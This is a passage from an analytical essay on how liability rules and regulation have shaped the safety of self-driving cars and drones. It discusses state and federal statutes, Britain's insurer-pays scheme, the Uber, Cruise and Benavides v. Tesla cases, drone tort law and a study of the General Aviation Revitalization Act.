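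Carmakers wanted the same legislatures to protect them from lawsuits over equipment they had not installed. Google was fitting its equipment to cars built by Toyota and others, and the manufacturers feared being sued over it. Florida's 2012 act protects the original manufacturer from suits over defects caused by converting a car to drive itself, but not over defects present when the car left the factory. Nevada and Michigan passed similar protections in 2013. California left them out of its 2012 law, and the carmakers' trade association complained publicly.

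This shield probably does little harm to safety, because a carmaker has little control over another company's sensors and an injured person can still sue the company that installed them. In nuclear power, by contrast, channeling protects a supplier even when its own faulty part causes the accident.

Florida and California required companies to show $5 million of insurance or an equivalent before testing self-driving cars, and Nevada later set the same figure. In 2019 Florida set a minimum of $1 million for robotaxi services. These sums would cover most crashes, but a jury later put the losses from a single Tesla crash at $129 million. The minimums matter most for small start-ups, because victims can collect from a large company's other assets.

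Michigan went further in 2016 by treating the automated driving system as the driver under traffic law. General Motors supported a part of the package that let carmakers run robotaxi networks if they assumed liability for every incident in which the automated system was at fault. Google and other technology companies objected that early drafts shut them out because they did not manufacture cars, and legislators added a way for them to qualify. GM then promoted similar bills in other states. Its willingness to accept liability is easier to understand if the same bill would have kept out its rivals. The act leaves courts to decide what it means for software to be "at fault".

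### An insurer that pays first

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the car's insurer pay when an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself. The victim does not have to find out whether the software, a sensor or a missed update caused the crash, and even the person in the driver's seat can claim. The insurer can then recover its payment from whoever was legally at fault, such as the manufacturer.

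This arrangement could preserve more of the manufacturer's incentive than individual lawsuits would. Suppose a software fault injures ten people in separate crashes, each claim is worth £50,000, and proving the fault costs £200,000. No victim could profitably sue the manufacturer alone, but an insurer that covered all ten cars could spend £200,000 to recover £500,000. If the claims were spread among ten insurers that did not cooperate, none of them would sue either. They might instead raise premiums for that model, which would put pressure on the manufacturer only if buyers noticed.

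The act also gives car owners some responsibility. An insurer can refuse to pay an insured person for injuries that resulted from altering the software or from skipping an update that the person knew was critical to safety. The insurer also owes nothing to the person in charge of the car if their carelessness in switching on the system was the only cause of the accident.

The 2018 rule applied only to vehicles on an official list of self-driving models, and the government never listed any. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 replaces the list with an authorization process and keeps the insurer's duty to pay. It also makes a company responsible for how each authorized vehicle drives, and it protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for most of what the car does while driving itself. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027.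 Britain therefore has no record yet of how its carefully designed early rule affects safety.

### A federal bill that keeps the right to sue

Under a savings clause in the American vehicle safety law of 1966, complying with a federal standard does not exempt a company from liability at common law, the law that judges have developed. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would extend that principle to automated driving. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the bill as potentially the first federal statute dedicated to autonomous vehicle safety.

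The bill covers only vehicles at automation Levels 3 to 5. Before selling one, a manufacturer would have to prepare a "safety case", a written, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe. States could not ban a vehicle that had a safety case or require manufacturers to send them separate crash reports. Under the February text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), a company could still be liable under common law even if it had prepared a safety case and reported crashes to the federal government.

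The clause matters because manufacturers would write their own safety cases, and the regulator would see them only on request. Without the clause, a company could argue that its safety case satisfied federal law and left nothing for a jury to decide. Under the clause, an injured person might even use the safety case to show which dangers the company knew about.

It would still leave room for some arguments over preemption. In the 2000 automobile safety case mentioned earlier, the Supreme Court blocked a claim over a missing airbag despite the savings clause, because the claim conflicted with the regulator's decision to let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. A detailed federal standard for automated driving could block claims in the same way.

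An industry group representing Waymo and carmakers pushed for the SELF DRIVE Act, which unions resisted (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads*, 2026). A House subcommittee approved the bill 12 to 11 on February 10 (FastDemocracy, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, 2026). Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, withdrew her sponsorship and voted no, but predicted that the parties would eventually reach an agreement (Smart Cities Dive, 2026).

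The full committee had still not agreed by mid-June, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). A committee had approved the truck framework by 62 votes to 2, but the full House had not passed it, despite the paper's title. The framework would require manufacturers to show that a self-driving truck performs at least as safely as one with a human driver. If Congress does not pass these bills before its term ends in January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

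### Tempe and San Francisco

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her, and each time it erased the record it needed to predict her path. Uber had turned off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had programmed a one-second delay before hard braking to reduce false alarms. Uber relied on a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to intervene, but she was looking at her phone.

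Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks for an undisclosed sum. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable, but a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the next year. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, the only criminal penalty in the case, although she had no control over the car's design.

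Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. When the company resumed autonomous driving on public roads in Pittsburgh that December, it used lower speeds and put two employees in each car, a practice it had dropped a few months before the crash. It also left the Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. No court had ordered these changes. The settlement may have contributed to them, but Uber also needed officials and the public to accept its cars again.

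Regulators mattered even more in the case of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later and accused the company of withholding footage of the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a collision.

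Cruise reportedly paid the woman between $8 million and $12 million. It also paid $1.5 million to settle with the federal safety regulator and $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of filing a false report. These payments were tiny compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise by the time it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. But losing the permits stopped Cruise from earning anything from driverless rides in its main market.

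### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. The facts come mainly from the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee overrode the limit with the accelerator and sped up to 62 while the car kept steering. He dropped his phone and reached down for it.

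The car ran a stop sign at a T-intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but did not sound a warning or brake.

McGee admitted that he had not been looking and that watching the road was his job. He also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. Tesla told drivers in its manual to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but its software let them turn it on elsewhere. In three months McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often got around them by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and starting Autopilot again.

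After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB had recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla did not respond. An expert for the victims concluded that the company already had the technology to block Autopilot on unsuitable roads (geofencing).

In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom ruled that the claims for defective design and inadequate warnings had enough evidence to go to a jury. She dismissed the claim that Tesla had built the car incorrectly. She also dismissed a claim over misleading statements, because Florida law required the victims themselves to have relied on the statements, and Benavides and Angulo were bystanders with no reason to study Tesla's marketing.

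Causation was the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. Their own experts conceded that McGee might have dropped his phone and crashed even without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign. The experts argued that Autopilot had made him complacent. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, lent this theory some support when it found that Autopilot's controls did too little to keep drivers attentive while its design encouraged them to trust it.

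On August 1, 2025, the jury put the victims' losses at $129 million and assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share came to about $43 million. The jurors added $200 million in punitive damages against the company, which had rejected an offer to settle for $60 million.

Dividing the fault weakens the incentive that compensatory damages provide. A design change that prevented this $129 million loss would have saved Tesla only $43 million in compensation. Punitive damages more than made up the difference, bringing Tesla's total to about 1.9 times the full loss. Under Shavell's formula for punitive damages, that multiple would be about right if Tesla escaped liability in a little under half of such crashes. Nobody knows the real proportion, partly because Tesla settles so many cases.

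### The appeal, and a conflicting ruling

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, which was still receiving new briefs in July 2026. One, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), comes from four business groups that support Tesla. It points out that Florida law judges a design by what was possible when the manufacturer made the product. In 2019, geofencing, cameras that monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane were not standard in the industry. Such automatic braking might also have made cars brake for obstacles that weren't there and caused other crashes.

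The groups add that nobody needs a warning that searching for a phone while driving is dangerous. They call liability for such obvious human error an "innovation tax", because a company that adds one safety feature could become liable for leaving out others. This argument has some force, because the verdict could make roads more dangerous if driver assistance prevents more crashes than it causes and carmakers can avoid liability by selling cars without it.

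But the verdict does not require Tesla to abandon driver assistance. The victims argued that Tesla knew drivers were misusing Autopilot, could have restricted it, and chose to keep collecting driving data instead. The brief is right that the restrictions were not yet standard, but at least one competitor had adopted two of them. GM's Super Cruise, which went on sale in 2017, worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention. A driver could not have turned it on where McGee crashed. It is harder to know whether McGee would have kept his eyes on the road if he had been driving without assistance.

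The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla. They want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). Applied to Tesla's $43 million share of compensatory damages, that limit would reduce the total from about $243 million to about $170 million. However, the $200 million punitive award is only about 1.6 times the full $129 million loss.

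Four months before Bloom's ruling, a Florida appeals court had sided with Tesla on punitive damages in *Tesla v. Banner*, a case about another 2019 death, in which a Model 3 on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a highway. The court found that Autopilot was "state-of-the-art" and met all industry and regulatory standards, so the family could not seek punitive damages. Bloom said *Banner* was decided at an earlier stage of litigation, without the evidence she had seen about Tesla's knowledge, its competitors' designs and its own ability to fix the problem. Complying with federal standards also meant little in 2019, because none governed how systems like Autopilot should keep drivers attentive.

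If the Eleventh Circuit removes the punitive damages, Tesla will owe less than the $60 million it refused to pay. More than seven years after the crash, companies still lack a firm rule on when a Level 2 system exposes them to punitive damages. The verdict binds only the parties, and other courts do not have to follow Bloom's ruling. Even an Eleventh Circuit decision would only interpret Florida law, which the Florida Supreme Court could later read differently.

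### What private settlements hide

The Benavides case is unusual because it reached a jury. In April 2024, just before trial, Tesla settled with the family of Walter Huang, who had died in 2018 when his Model X hit a highway barrier on Autopilot. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reported another settlement in September 2026. In that case, a Model S hit a fire truck on a California highway in 2023, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. The judge had allowed claims that Tesla misled customers through the name "Autopilot" and Elon Musk's statements, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The settlement terms are confidential.

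Other companies learn even less from a secret settlement than from a public one. If ten firms use the same risky design and one secretly pays $20 million to settle a claim, the other nine may still assume that the design carries no legal cost. Secrecy can also keep internal documents from regulators and later victims. After Tempe, other developers could learn from the NTSB's detailed public report, but the board investigates only a small share of road crashes.

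NHTSA has partly filled this gap since 2021 by ordering companies to report crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. For Level 3 to 5 vehicles, the SELF DRIVE Act would replace that order with a public database and quarterly reports of miles driven. The mileage data would let outsiders calculate crash rates, which they cannot do from a list of crashes alone. The mileage reporting requirement would expire after five years unless the regulator extended it by two.

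### The industry returns to the legislature

Five months after the Benavides verdict, a Florida senator introduced a bill to shield manufacturers and developers of "advanced driving systems", including Level 2 systems such as Autopilot. Florida Senate's *SB 1616* (2026) would have barred claims over a system's design, warnings or performance unless the plaintiff proved one of four exceptions by clear and convincing evidence. Plaintiffs in civil cases usually have to meet a much lower standard, showing only that a claim is more likely true than not.

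The bill would have taken effect in July 2026, so it was not an attempt to cancel the verdict. But applying its exceptions to the Benavides evidence shows how much the bill would have changed.

| Exception in SB 1616 | Evidence in the Benavides case | Would the exception have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| A known manufacturing defect in a hardware component directly caused the harm | The judge dismissed the manufacturing claim | No |
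| The system did not comply with a federal safety standard for advanced driving systems | No such standard governed Autopilot's use or driver monitoring | No |
| The system was operating outside its operational design domain | Tesla's manual advised against using the steering feature on such a road, but this exception does not apply to Level 1 or 2 cars | No |
| The company committed fraud or intentionally concealed a known defect that put the plaintiff at unreasonable risk | The victims accused Tesla of exaggerating Autopilot's abilities and publishing misleading safety figures | Possibly |

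The third row is the most revealing. The victims' best evidence was that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not meant for, and the bill made that evidence irrelevant for this kind of car. Their only realistic option would have been to claim fraud, and Tesla could have answered that the danger was public because the NTSB had published its recommendation in 2017. The jury's punitive award also required clear and convincing evidence, but Florida allows such awards for gross negligence, which need not involve deception. The two claims that succeeded would therefore probably have failed under the bill.

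A victim of a driverless car could have fared even worse. If a software error caused a robotaxi to hit a pedestrian on a road within its design domain, none of the exceptions would normally apply. The pedestrian would have no human driver to sue, and the bill offered no compensation fund in return for the lost claim. The bill was also poorly drafted, since one subsection barred claims for breach of warranty and another preserved them.

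The Florida Senate's record shows that the bill died in the Judiciary Committee on March 13, 2026, without a vote. It may return, because a firm that lobbies for Tesla in Florida had recently started working specifically on liability for driver assistance, according to 凤凰网.

Some members of Congress want to reverse the savings clause in the 1966 law. The House Transportation Committee's *Amendment Offered by Mr. Mast of Florida* (2026), offered in May, would replace "does not exempt" with "exempts" where a manufacturer met but did not exceed a federal standard. The U.S. Senate's *Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in August with a House version, has the same aim.

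The American Trucking Associations argue that juries are imposing stricter requirements than the regulator did when the equipment was made. In 2024, a St. Louis jury ordered the trailer maker Wabash to pay $462 million, although the company said its trailer met every federal requirement. A manufacturer cannot redesign a trailer it sold 15 years earlier, so the group's complaint about uncertainty is fair. But the 1966 law treats federal standards as minimums. If meeting them ended liability, a manufacturer that discovered a new danger would have no legal reason to act until the regulator updated the standards. It is also unclear how such a rule would affect a feature that no federal standard covers.

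Walford (2026), in *Ralph Nader to Uber*, reports that Nader, whose book *Unsafe at Any Speed* helped bring about the 1966 law, has accused Congress of dismantling it. On the other side, Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, calls the industry that profits from car accidents the biggest obstacle to safer cars. Plaintiffs' lawyers earn money from crashes, so they have a reason to oppose liability shields whether or not the shields are good policy. They are also one of the few organized groups with an interest in preserving bystanders' right to sue.

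### Where the safety changes came from

The early statutes are hard to link to any particular design improvement. They made testing lawful, required insurance and, in California, created a permit that the state could revoke. The power to revoke permits had a large effect on Cruise, but it came from regulation, not liability rules.

Most of the changes to Autopilot also preceded the verdict. Tesla began using cabin cameras to monitor drivers in 2021. In December 2023, after NHTSA's investigation, it recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings and suspend Autopilot access for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. One of the victims' experts thought this remedy would probably have kept McGee from using Autopilot on the day of the crash. Tesla still did not limit Autopilot to suitable roads, and NHTSA opened a new investigation after counting 20 crashes in recalled cars.

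Tesla dropped the name "Autopilot" from its California marketing in early 2026, six months after the verdict. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles had pursued Tesla over the name for years and had threatened to suspend its license to sell cars. The verdict may have added pressure, but the department had set a deadline. Lawsuits probably influenced some earlier decisions too, since Tesla faced several long before a jury ruled against it. Outsiders can rarely detect that influence because companies do not announce product changes made to avoid lawsuits.

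GM restricted Super Cruise to mapped highways before any court or regulator required it. It may have done so out of concern for its reputation, fear of liability or engineering caution. Tesla sold a less restricted system under the same state tort laws, so the general threat of lawsuits evidently did not make every company equally careful.

Waymo has the best safety record for which there is substantial data. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, the company found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

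Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on how well it matched its cars' driving to human driving on similar roads. Police records miss many minor human crashes, so analysts must estimate the true number. Human drivers also have older cars than Waymo's on average, and some are drunk. Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison. The US road death rate is roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, which implies only about three deaths over the distance Waymo studied. Waymo's results do not apply to Tesla or any other company.

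Cars with a low average crash rate can also behave dangerously in specific situations. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses. In July 2026 federal officials told developers to stop their vehicles from obstructing police, fire trucks and ambulances (Law360, *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*). Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) describes plans for federal rules on how autonomous vehicles behave. Companies are likely to influence those rules, since Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) calls the next 18 months "a window of uncommon opportunity" for doing so.

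Nobody can say how much liability contributed to Waymo's safety record. The company has stronger legal incentives than the seller of a Level 2 system, because it operates its own cars and has no human driver to share the blame. Its parent, Alphabet, has enough money to pay for any ordinary crash. But Waymo also depends on permits and on passengers who can choose another taxi, so any of these pressures could explain its care.

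## Drones, where safety rules came first and liability was left to the courts

American states write most of the liability law for self-driving cars, and some also issue the permits. For drones, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides who may fly, where and how, while state tort law mostly determines who pays when a drone hurts someone. Congress has limited the liability of companies that made older light aircraft, but it has passed no general liability statute for drones.

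### The federal rules of flight

The FAA's main rule for commercial drones, Part 107, dates from 2016 and covers aircraft of up to 55 pounds. Pilots must pass a test, keep the drone in sight and generally stay below 400 feet. In 2021 the agency began allowing some flights over people and at night, according to Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*.

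The 2021 changes gave manufacturers numerical limits to test their drones against, whereas negligence law requires only reasonable care. To qualify for one category of flights over people, a drone must injure a person no more severely than a rigid object delivering 11 foot-pounds of energy would. A second category allows 25 foot-pounds but restricts where the drone may fly. Leloudas and Bulut's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Strict Product Liability in the UK* reports that British investigators estimated a 1.4-kilogram drone falling eight meters could kill someone. That fall produces about 81 foot-pounds, ignoring air resistance.

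Companies that want to fly drones beyond the operator's sight still need case-by-case permission. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which would let qualified operators make such flights routinely (CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*). The agency missed a February 2026 deadline set by President Trump, and DroneXL (2026) blames a dispute over which aircraft must give way. On December 3, four days before a deadline set by Congress, the final rule was still under White House review (Ryan 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

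The dispute over right of way is also about liability. A drone flown under Part 107 must now yield to every other aircraft. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would have to yield to the drone in some circumstances, though not near airports or over the most densely populated areas. Courts in many states treat breaking a safety rule as negligence or as evidence of it. The new rule could therefore shift blame for a collision from the drone company to the pilot of the crewed aircraft, even though Congress would not have voted on any liability provision.

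### The model act that failed

The Uniform Law Commission, whose members draft model laws for states to adopt, tried to write a drone tort act in advance. It had written a similar model act for airplanes in 1922, which 23 states adopted. That act recognized that landowners own the air above their land but allowed flights that did not interfere with the use of the land or endanger people below.

GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020) traces the drone act through nine public drafts between March 2018 and June 2019. The first four set a boundary 100 or 200 feet above the land and any structures on it. Flying below that height without permission would generally be trespass, even if it did no harm. Supporters said this would give landowners a clear right and operators a clear rule. Opponents said that people on the ground cannot reliably judge a drone's height and that the boundary would conflict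 with federal control of the airspace.

Drone companies strongly opposed this version. Aloft's *Uniform Law Commission Unites Drone Industry* lists the drone maker DJI, Amazon and BNSF Railway among the opponents. The Commercial Drone Alliance, an industry group, said the draft would restrain an industry that could add billions of dollars to the economy (DRONELIFE (2018)). Lawyers for the FAA and its parent department also objected, saying the line would be in tension with decades of federal court decisions.

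In 2019 the drafting committee replaced the line with a test of "substantial interference". A court would weigh 12 factors, such as the flight's height, duration, frequency and purpose, along with anything else it considered relevant. *Game of Drones*, an article from the law firm Wiley, lists the US Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups for drones, wireless companies and consumer electronics among the draft's industry supporters.

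Real estate lawyers opposed the new test, and the American Bar Association's property law section called it unworkable. Henry Smith, a Harvard professor leading work on an influential summary of property law, complained that it extended "the navigable airspace down to the grass tops". A member of the drafting committee warned that landowners would have to sue to find out whether a flight was lawful, and that courts might treat a failure to object as consent to later flights.

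Both sides had a point. Suppose a delivery flight is worth $3 and crosses 50 gardens. If the noise costs each household 10 cents, the flight does $5 of harm and should not take place. But no household could show substantial interference, so the company would pay nothing and the flight would go ahead. If the noise costs each household only 2 cents, the total harm is $1 and the flight is worthwhile, yet under the first drafts one owner could block the route by refusing permission.

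The commission withdrew the draft at its July 2019 annual meeting and suspended the project in January 2020. At the 2019 meeting it also approved a model act on automated vehicles, which appears in the Illinois Legislative Reference Bureau's *Report of the Illinois Delegation to the National Conference of Commissioners* (2019). Cars use public roads, so that act did not have to settle who controls the space above private land.

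Homeowners, one of the groups that drones might harm, were better organized than Olson's theory would suggest. They could already imagine a drone over the garden, and property lawyers had long represented their interests. People whom a falling drone might injure had no comparable group. The drafts concentrated on trespass and privacy, so even if the commission had approved one, it would have done little to settle who pays for an injury.

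States have instead set their own rules, and at least 44 had passed some kind of drone law by 2022, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Drone Laws* (2022). Nevada lets a landowner sue over a flight below 250 feet if the same operator has flown there before and the owner has objected. The Chamber wants courts to apply existing law, and its *Torts of the Future* calls new tort doctrines for drones "neither necessary nor desirable". The Chamber's support for the 2019 draft fits that position, because the substantial interference test came from the law for ordinary aircraft.

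### What courts have decided

In 2015 William Merideth of Kentucky shot down a drone that he said was over his property. Its owner, John David Boggs, sued in federal court for $1,500 and a ruling that landowners may not shoot at drones in US airspace. The judge dismissed *Boggs v. Merideth* in March 2017 because it was essentially a state tort claim that did not belong in federal court (ABA Journal's *Federal judge tosses suit against property owner who shot down hovering drone*). The drone industry had feared a harmful precedent, according to *Boggs v. Merideth Crashes On Lack of Jurisdiction*, but the court never decided whether the drone was trespassing.

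*Singer v. City of Newton*, decided six months later, went further. Newton, Massachusetts, had required owners to register drones with the city, banned flights below 400 feet over private land without the landowner's permission, and banned flying out of the operator's sight. Since the FAA generally keeps drones below 400 feet, the altitude rule left them almost nowhere to fly. A federal judge held that federal law preempted all three provisions. The ruling limits what cities can regulate, but it does not stop an injured person from suing, and the federal aviation statute has a savings clause that preserves other legal remedies.

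Injury cases have produced even less law. The Chamber mentions several suits by people hit by drones but names none of them. Two guests at a New Hampshire wedding sued the groom after a drone struck them in 2016. In Seattle, a man whose drone knocked a woman unconscious at a 2015 parade was sentenced to 30 days in jail, but that criminal case set no standard for civil claims. No appeals court ruling has become a leading authority on how careful a drone operator must be.

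Higher courts rarely get the chance to set a rule on drone liability, partly because most claims are too small to justify the cost of an appeal. At $300 an hour, the $1,500 that Boggs wanted would pay for five hours of a lawyer's time. A hobbyist may have little money, and an insurer that covers the accident will usually prefer to settle. Victims may also have trouble finding the operator. Most drones must now broadcast an identification number, but only the authorities can match it to a name.

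### Britain's bargain of 1920

Britain settled liability for falling aircraft in 1920, when civil aviation was just beginning. Parliament took away landowners' right to sue over flights at a reasonable height and in return made aircraft owners strictly liable for damage on the ground. Under the current version, *Civil Aviation Act 1982, Section 76* (1982), a victim has to prove only that the aircraft, or something falling from it, caused the loss. The owner has a defense only if the victim's negligence contributed to the loss. Ireland adopted nearly the same wording in its *Air Navigation and Transport Act, 1936* (Irish Statute Book, 1936).

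The British rule covered drones without new legislation because drones are aircraft. The rule also meets the test for a fair bargain better than the American shipowners' act did, because the public gave up a claim for harmless overflight and gained a stronger claim for injury, with no cap on damages.

The 1922 American model act also made aircraft owners strictly liable for injuries on the ground. Most of the states that adopted this rule later dropped it as flying came to seem less dangerous, and American courts now generally require proof of negligence. New Jersey and a few other states kept strict liability. This history fits the suggestion that early laws that widen liability are easier to undo than early laws that cap it, though British aircraft owners have been strictly liable for more than a century.

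Leloudas and Bulut find a weakness in the British rule, which makes the owner pay even when faulty software caused the crash. The owner can try to recover the money from the manufacturer, but the sales contract may limit such claims, so the manufacturer may pay little even though it could fix the fault in every drone. The victim can also sue the manufacturer directly under a 1987 product liability act, but it is unclear whether that act covers software supplied separately or faults that develop after the sale.

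The European Union has updated its product liability rules to include software, for products sold from December 9, 2026, but Britain has not. In April 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, acknowledged that product liability for aircraft relying on AI may need more work (*Aviation autonomy final report summary*, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomous Drones and Legal Uncertainties* examines a hypothetical case in which an autonomous drone falls on people and finds that developers would face legal uncertainty under both English and German law. An early rule about who pays the victim can therefore leave it unclear who ultimately bears the cost.

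### Compulsory insurance

A 2004 EU regulation requires aircraft operators to insure against injuring other people. For aircraft under 500 kilograms, the minimum cover is about $1 million. The regulation exempts model aircraft under 20 kilograms, including many hobby drones, but Germany requires insurance for those too. Britain kept the rule after leaving the EU. Each country still decides whether the operator is strictly liable or liable only for negligence.

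Part 107 does not require insurance. Delivery companies that the FAA certifies as air carriers must carry it, but the FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) counts only seven certified drone operators. An uninsured American hobbyist who seriously injures someone may therefore be unable to pay the damages, while a victim in Germany can expect an insurer to pay.

Insurance probably does more to compensate victims than to improve safety. A hobby policy in Germany typically costs less than €100 a year, so an insurer cannot afford to monitor how each customer flies. It can more easily check the maintenance records and training of a company with hundreds of drones.

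### A thin safety record

British incident figures are not enough to tell whether drone flying became safer. Leloudas and Bulut report that drone notifications to accident investigators fell from 191 in 2021 to 138 in 2022 and 54 in 2024. But the figures do not account for hours flown, and operators of many small drones do not have to report a failure that seriously injures nobody and involves no crewed aircraft. Police recorded more than 6,000 drone incidents in 2023, about 11% of which involved criminal offenses. As of October 2025, no drone had killed anyone in Britain.

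Of the 54 incidents in 2024, 26 involved failed components or a lost data link. Leloudas and Bulut treat these as product failures, which supports their argument that manufacturers should bear more liability. But some may have had other causes, since a pilot can lose the link by flying too far away. Another 24 were losses of control, a category that mixes technical faults with pilot error.

American data are no better for this purpose. The FAA receives more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports, but most are sightings that cannot be confirmed. A few collisions are well documented. In 2017 a drone hit an Army helicopter near New York, and in January 2025 another punched a hole in the wing of a plane fighting the Palisades fire in Los Angeles. Both pilots had lost sight of their drones and were flying in restricted airspace, so safety rules already prohibited what they did. The second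 pilot agreed to pay about $65,000 for repairs, but this did not cover the cost of being without the plane for several days.

This evidence is too limited to show whether Britain's early strict liability made drones safer than American negligence law did. Serious injuries are rare, the two countries count incidents differently, and manufacturers sell much the same drones in both.

The argument that regulation has made the timing of liability rules less important is stronger for pilots. Suppose a hobbyist with $50,000 in assets flies over a crowd, with a one in 100,000 chance of causing a $2 million injury. The expected harm is $20, but even under strict liability the expected liability is only 50 cents, because the hobbyist can pay at most $50,000. A one in 1,000 chance of a $5,000 fine adds an expected penalty of $5. That is still less than the expected harm, but it is ten times the expected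 liability, and the fine can be imposed even if no one is hurt. Federal law now allows fines of up to $75,000 per violation.

The FAA can also act quickly against companies. In December 2024 several drones fell during a holiday show in Orlando, Florida, and one struck a seven-year-old boy, who needed heart surgery. The agency suspended the operator's permission to fly many drones at once, long before a court could have reached a verdict in a lawsuit.

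Liability may matter more for precautions that regulators leave to manufacturers. DJI, the largest drone maker, used to program its drones to stay out of airspace around airports and other sensitive sites unless that airspace was unlocked. In January 2025, days after the collision over Los Angeles, it replaced most of these blocks in the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss. The FAA had never required the blocks, and DJI said operators should decide whether to fly. It had already made a similar change in much of Europe, where strict liability for damage on the ground is common but falls mainly on the owner or operator.

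## What studies find when liability is cut or widened

Some laws changed liability for certain products or places but not for similar ones. Comparing the two groups gives better evidence on how liability affects safety than the drone figures or the research on FOSTA, which did not allow such a comparison. Economists take the change in accidents in the affected group and subtract the change in the unaffected group over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, is reliable only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the change in the law.

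### Light aircraft that turned 18

Lawsuits against makers of light aircraft multiplied in the 1970s and 1980s. Planes last for decades, so Cessna, Beech and Piper could be sued over aircraft they had built in the 1930s. Annual sales of new light aircraft fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994.

In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act. It ended manufacturers' liability for most accidents in aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once the aircraft was 18 years old. This immediately covered about two-thirds of the fleet. A replacement part starts its own 18-year period. People hurt on the ground can still sue over an older plane, and the act does not protect a manufacturer that knowingly hid safety information from the FAA.

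Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the age limit to separate the effect of owners' care from that of makers' care. A maker cannot redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago, so a change in accidents at that age should come from the people who own and fly it. In a sample of 20,000 aircraft followed from 1982 to 2003, a plane was about 11% less likely to have an accident in a given year once its maker was no longer liable. The estimate was 13.6% in the version published in 2012, according to Tabarrok's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013).

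Their explanation is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the loss. Suppose an inspection costs an owner $1,000 and prevents $1,500 of expected losses. An owner who expects to recover half of any loss from the maker would save only $750 by inspecting, and so skips the inspection. Without the right to sue, the owner would save the full $1,500, and so pays for the inspection.

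Owners and pilots seemed to change their habits. The share of planes in active use fell by about 5%, and night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by about two-thirds from a low level. Nobody records the precautions taken on uneventful flights, so the study looked at accidents that officials blamed on weather alone, on the assumption that these strike careful and careless pilots alike. In those accidents, seat belt use, flight plans and recent inspections became more common after the act. The assumption is only roughly right, since careful pilots are probably better at avoiding storms.

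The economists tested the main result by pretending that the act had passed in 1987, and the result held up because they found no fall in accidents. When they compared only planes aged 17 and 19, accidents fell by about 15%, but the fall was not statistically significant. The working paper found a drop only in minor accidents, while the published version also found fewer major accidents that didn't involve mechanical failure. It is therefore less certain that the act saved lives than that it reduced accidents.

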